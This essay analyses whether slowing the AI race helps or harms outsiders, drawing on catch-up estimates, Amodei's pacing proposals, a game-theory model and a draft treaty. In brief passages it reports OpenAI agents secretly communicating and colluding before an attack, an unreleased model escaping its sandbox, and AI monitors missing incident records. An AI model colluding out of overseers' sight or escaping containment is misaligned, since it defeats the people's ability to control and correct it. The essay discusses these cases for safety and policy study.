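Alignment may be a solvable engineering problem. If it is, racers would have a strong reason to share the solution, because nobody wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Even during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues accept that one country's safety research could protect everyone, but they worry that a race would leave less time to find a solution and would make joint research harder. The least cautious developer might also ignore the solution. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

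Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to race hard so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety when it mattered most. This could work if the lead was large and the United States chose to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly to be overtaken, and they see little sign that the current American administration would make alignment a priority.

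Others hope that several AI systems would keep one another in check, so that a dangerous one would face opponents as capable as itself. A race between companies helps because it produces several strong systems. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged records from its models' tests and training, which no human team could have read. But an earlier AI search missed a set of records containing the fourth incident, so this kind of checking isn't yet reliable.

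AI systems might also cooperate with each other against people. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were secretly communicating and working together before the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents came from one company and were working on similar tasks, so their behavior is weak evidence that systems from rival companies would do the same. The best checks on an AI system would probably come from systems with different developers and training, but rivals are reluctant to give each other's AI access to their computers.

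Competition also funds defences. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company worked with the US government to give Mythos 5 first to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", in which AI can help people find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Every weakness they fix is one fewer for an escaped AI to use. Without competition, there might be less money and fewer capable tools for this work.

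Both companies sell the tools they recommend, and OpenAI itself says the advantage may be temporary. These defences are also better at keeping intruders out than at controlling an AI that already works inside a lab with its developer's permission. Controlling such an AI requires limits on what the lab's own systems can do. Those limits slow research, so they are among the precautions a lab in a race is most tempted to relax.

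## Whether slowing down would help or hurt outsiders

The leaders could make an uncontrolled AI less likely by slowing down. Critics reply that everyone behind the leaders would then catch up. If so, a third party would win because the leaders slowed down rather than because they raced.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered that a one-sided American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investments. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat this as a typical version of the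 objection to slowing down.

But China is one of the two racers, so a bystander gets a chance to win only if both slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates how long catching up would take. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the point where the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how far that is from superintelligence.

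### Followers that copy slow down too

How much of its lead the leader loses by pausing depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Suppose a follower is three months behind, roughly the gap Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, and the leader stops for six weeks. If the follower does all its own research, it gains six weeks and keeps them, so the lead halves.

A follower that only copies, reproducing each advance three months after the leader makes it, also halves the gap at first, because it still has three months of the leader's earlier work to copy. But three months after the pause began, it reaches the point where the leader stopped. It then has nothing new to copy for six weeks and falls back to three months behind. Even if the leader paused for a year, this follower could catch up but not get ahead.

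Most followers do some of each. If a share s of a follower's progress is its own, a pause of d days permanently shortens the leader's lead by s × d days. In the table, the lead starts at 93 days, Raschka's figure for early December 2026, and each pause is a complete stop.

| Length of pause | Lead left if the follower does all its own research | If half its progress is its own | If it only copies |
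|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 79 days | 86 days | 93 days |
| 42 days | 51 days | 72 days | 93 days |
| 60 days | 33 days | 63 days | 93 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 48 days | 93 days |

Nobody has measured s for the Chinese labs. Their quiet months after Anthropic made distillation harder suggest s is below 1, and Moonshot's later success with its own reinforcement learning suggests it is well above 0.

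When one lab pauses, another leading lab is usually the first to benefit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic pauses, OpenAI is better placed to benefit than a small lab or a company in a third country.

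The one partial test of slowing down came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a further reason, early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks and shared first place in Epoch AI's index in October, so no outsider had passed it. The pause was too short and too limited to show what a long one would do.

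### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

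The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. That is about 3 per cent of a three-month lead, although the delay itself is nearly half as long as the lead.

If one training run starts six weeks late, the company reaches a dangerous level of ability only two to three days later, because Anthropic's researchers and their AI assistants keep working in the meantime and the run uses whatever they discover. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13 per cent more out of the same chips. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days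 of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up of unused ideas an "algorithmic overhang".

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the opposite doubt, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for their later training anyway, so it would have lost almost nothing from the delay.

A waiting period, by contrast, delays the use of the AI assistants themselves. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that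 a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The wait applies to every new model, so the delays accumulate, but each wait adds less than 60 days because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses this as far too little. He makes what he calls an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the danger point. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but Gould and Bostock's model gives a delay of just 37 days.

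The catch-up objection would be strong if only American companies observed a 60-day wait and Chinese labs three months behind kept up their pace. A four-month delay is longer than that lead. The objection would be weaker if the true gap were nearer 12 months, or if the Chinese labs could not match the last stretch with far fewer chips. Lifland accepts that the American lead is much too short for the years of slowdown he thinks necessary. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research now and try hard to reach a deal with China. He thinks it should resume only if China is determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

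### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He did not want a general pause, but he thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk.

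*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require frontier companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases and training runs that put the public at unacceptable risk, and a waiting period would limit how fast AI could speed up its own development.

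Amodei's answer to the objection that followers would catch up is to slow them down as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, and that he backs three bills on export controls. Tighter controls would make waiting safer for American labs, but they could also make chips harder to get in countries that had no part in the race.

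David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but small makers of custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, and half if it were $100 million.

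The effect on outsiders depends largely on whom the law covers. Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, so a firm that adapts small models for hospitals or banks might never face these costs. A small lab close to the frontier would face them just as it became a threat to the leaders. Sacks is right to worry about new competitors, though the small custom model seems to be the wrong example. Safety advocates would object to a blanket exemption for small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

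The waiting period could favour the smaller lab. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so under a law with the same wording, the waiting period would not apply to a follower until it had caught up. When Japanese chip makers cut their output together in the 1980s, Korean newcomers expanded to fill the gap. Leading labs that agreed to slow down could leave a similar opening.

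As of early December 2026, none of this was law. The leading labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. OpenAI's leaders had also proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Under that proposal, each lab would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask whether a state would ever choose to pause for selfish reasons. In their game, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. A racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is slower, but completely safe if it wins.

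A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W = 1, the winner takes everything. Loss of control gives each state a payoff of −C, where C can be larger than 1 because a catastrophe may be worse than victory is good.

The gap in capability, Δ, sets the frontrunner's chance of winning when both make the same choice:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

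Here σ stands for technological uncertainty. When it is small, even a slight lead is nearly certain to win.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the rules for pausing come out as follows:

- If the other side pauses, the frontrunner should pause when C is at least 5.18(1 − P) − 1, and the laggard when C is at least 5.18P − 1.
- If the other side races, the frontrunner should pause when C is at least 19.7(1 − P) − 1, and the laggard when C is at least 19.7P − 1.

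The table shows what happens at three sizes of gap.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning (P) | Both race | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 80% | C below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.1 | Never | Above 3.1 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | Above 3.7 |

Closely matched rivals have the most to gain from skimping on safety, so fear of the other side can keep them racing even when both would prefer a joint pause. A frontrunner with a large lead has room to be careful, but this gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

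The catch-up objection is right that pausing gives the laggard an opening, but it doesn't follow that the frontrunner should race. Take a frontrunner with a 90 per cent chance of winning and a C of 2. If it pauses and the laggard races, its chance of winning falls to 67 per cent and the laggard's rises from 10 to 33 per cent. The frontrunner still does better by pausing, with an expected payoff of 0.57 instead of 0.47, because it avoids its own 15 per cent risk of disaster.

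Pausing becomes easier when victory matters less (lower W) or the technology is less certain (higher σ). For evenly matched rivals, lowering W to 0.7 cuts the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 instead cuts them to 0.8 and 2.2. States act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that this perceived danger is rising.

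The game's "moratorium" is closer to a careful race than to a halt, because a pausing state can still win and build superintelligence. The game has no bystander, although Roussel and colleagues expect that extra players would make a stable pause less likely.

The formula for winning can be extended to three states. Suppose two tied leaders pause and each lose 0.15 in capability, while a third state keeps racing. If the third state started 0.5 behind, its chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. If it started only 0.15 behind, its chance rises from 10 to 33 per cent. As in the truel, the rivals' choices make a large difference to a near-peer, but a distant bystander still has very little chance of winning.

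### How a treaty could bind everyone else

A joint pause can last only if third parties can't use it to overtake the countries that paused. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to address this problem. The institute thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the treaty and be the first members of its executive council. The halt could last for decades.

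The treaty's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a lab could not legally repeat that run.

To enforce the limit, governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, each performing around 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about two years to reach the upper limit. Kazakhstan could still run existing models in its planned data centre, but inspectors would need access.

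The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would undermine the limits on chips. If the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could match what takes 10²⁴ today. One discovery could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved about two years of ordinary progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make it easier to monitor.

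States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If a state still pursued superintelligence, members could disrupt its programme. Outsiders would then face both great powers at once and lose their bargaining position.

The design has serious weaknesses, several of which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Inspections could leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. A member could run a hidden project, and because the chips would still exist, a state that broke away might quickly resume AI development. An approach to AI that used far less computation would escape the limits. Neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept such terms.

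### Can middle powers press for a halt?

States outside the race have reasons to want a slowdown, because they share the danger and have little control over it. In September 2026 a group of 21 countries, including the Netherlands, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The United States and China did not take part. In *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed similar calls by world leaders at the UN that week but said the urgency required practical solutions. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

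A halt by these countries alone would change little. But tracking new chips to enforce a treaty would be much harder without Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the draft treaty leaves room on its council for states with special influence over AI development. These four also have some of the most to lose from a treaty, because a halt would cut demand for the chips and machines they sell.

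### Racing and pausing compared

| Bystander | The race continues | One leader pauses | The United States and China pause together |
|---|---|---|---|
| State outside the race | Offers from both sides, but a growing gap in ability | Little change, since the other leader gains first | Less to bargain with; could catch up in years if no treaty binds it |
| Smaller lab | Can copy the leaders unless they pull away or hide their methods | Gains ground, and keeps it only through its own research | Could overtake from outside a treaty; frozen in place inside one |
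| Uncontrolled AI system | Weaker testing, more chips and more authority | Less likely at the lab that pauses; depends on who takes the lead | Least likely if monitoring works; a hidden project is the main danger |

A one-sided pause has the least certain effect on the uncontrolled system. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, described a hypothetical lab that puts the chance of things going well at about 80 per cent if it leads and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster, from 20 to 40 per cent. The argument is sound if the lab is that much safer than its rivals, but every lab has an interest in believing this about itself.

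A short pause could still reduce the danger if the lab used it to find a fault and told the other labs, which could then fix the same fault in their own systems.
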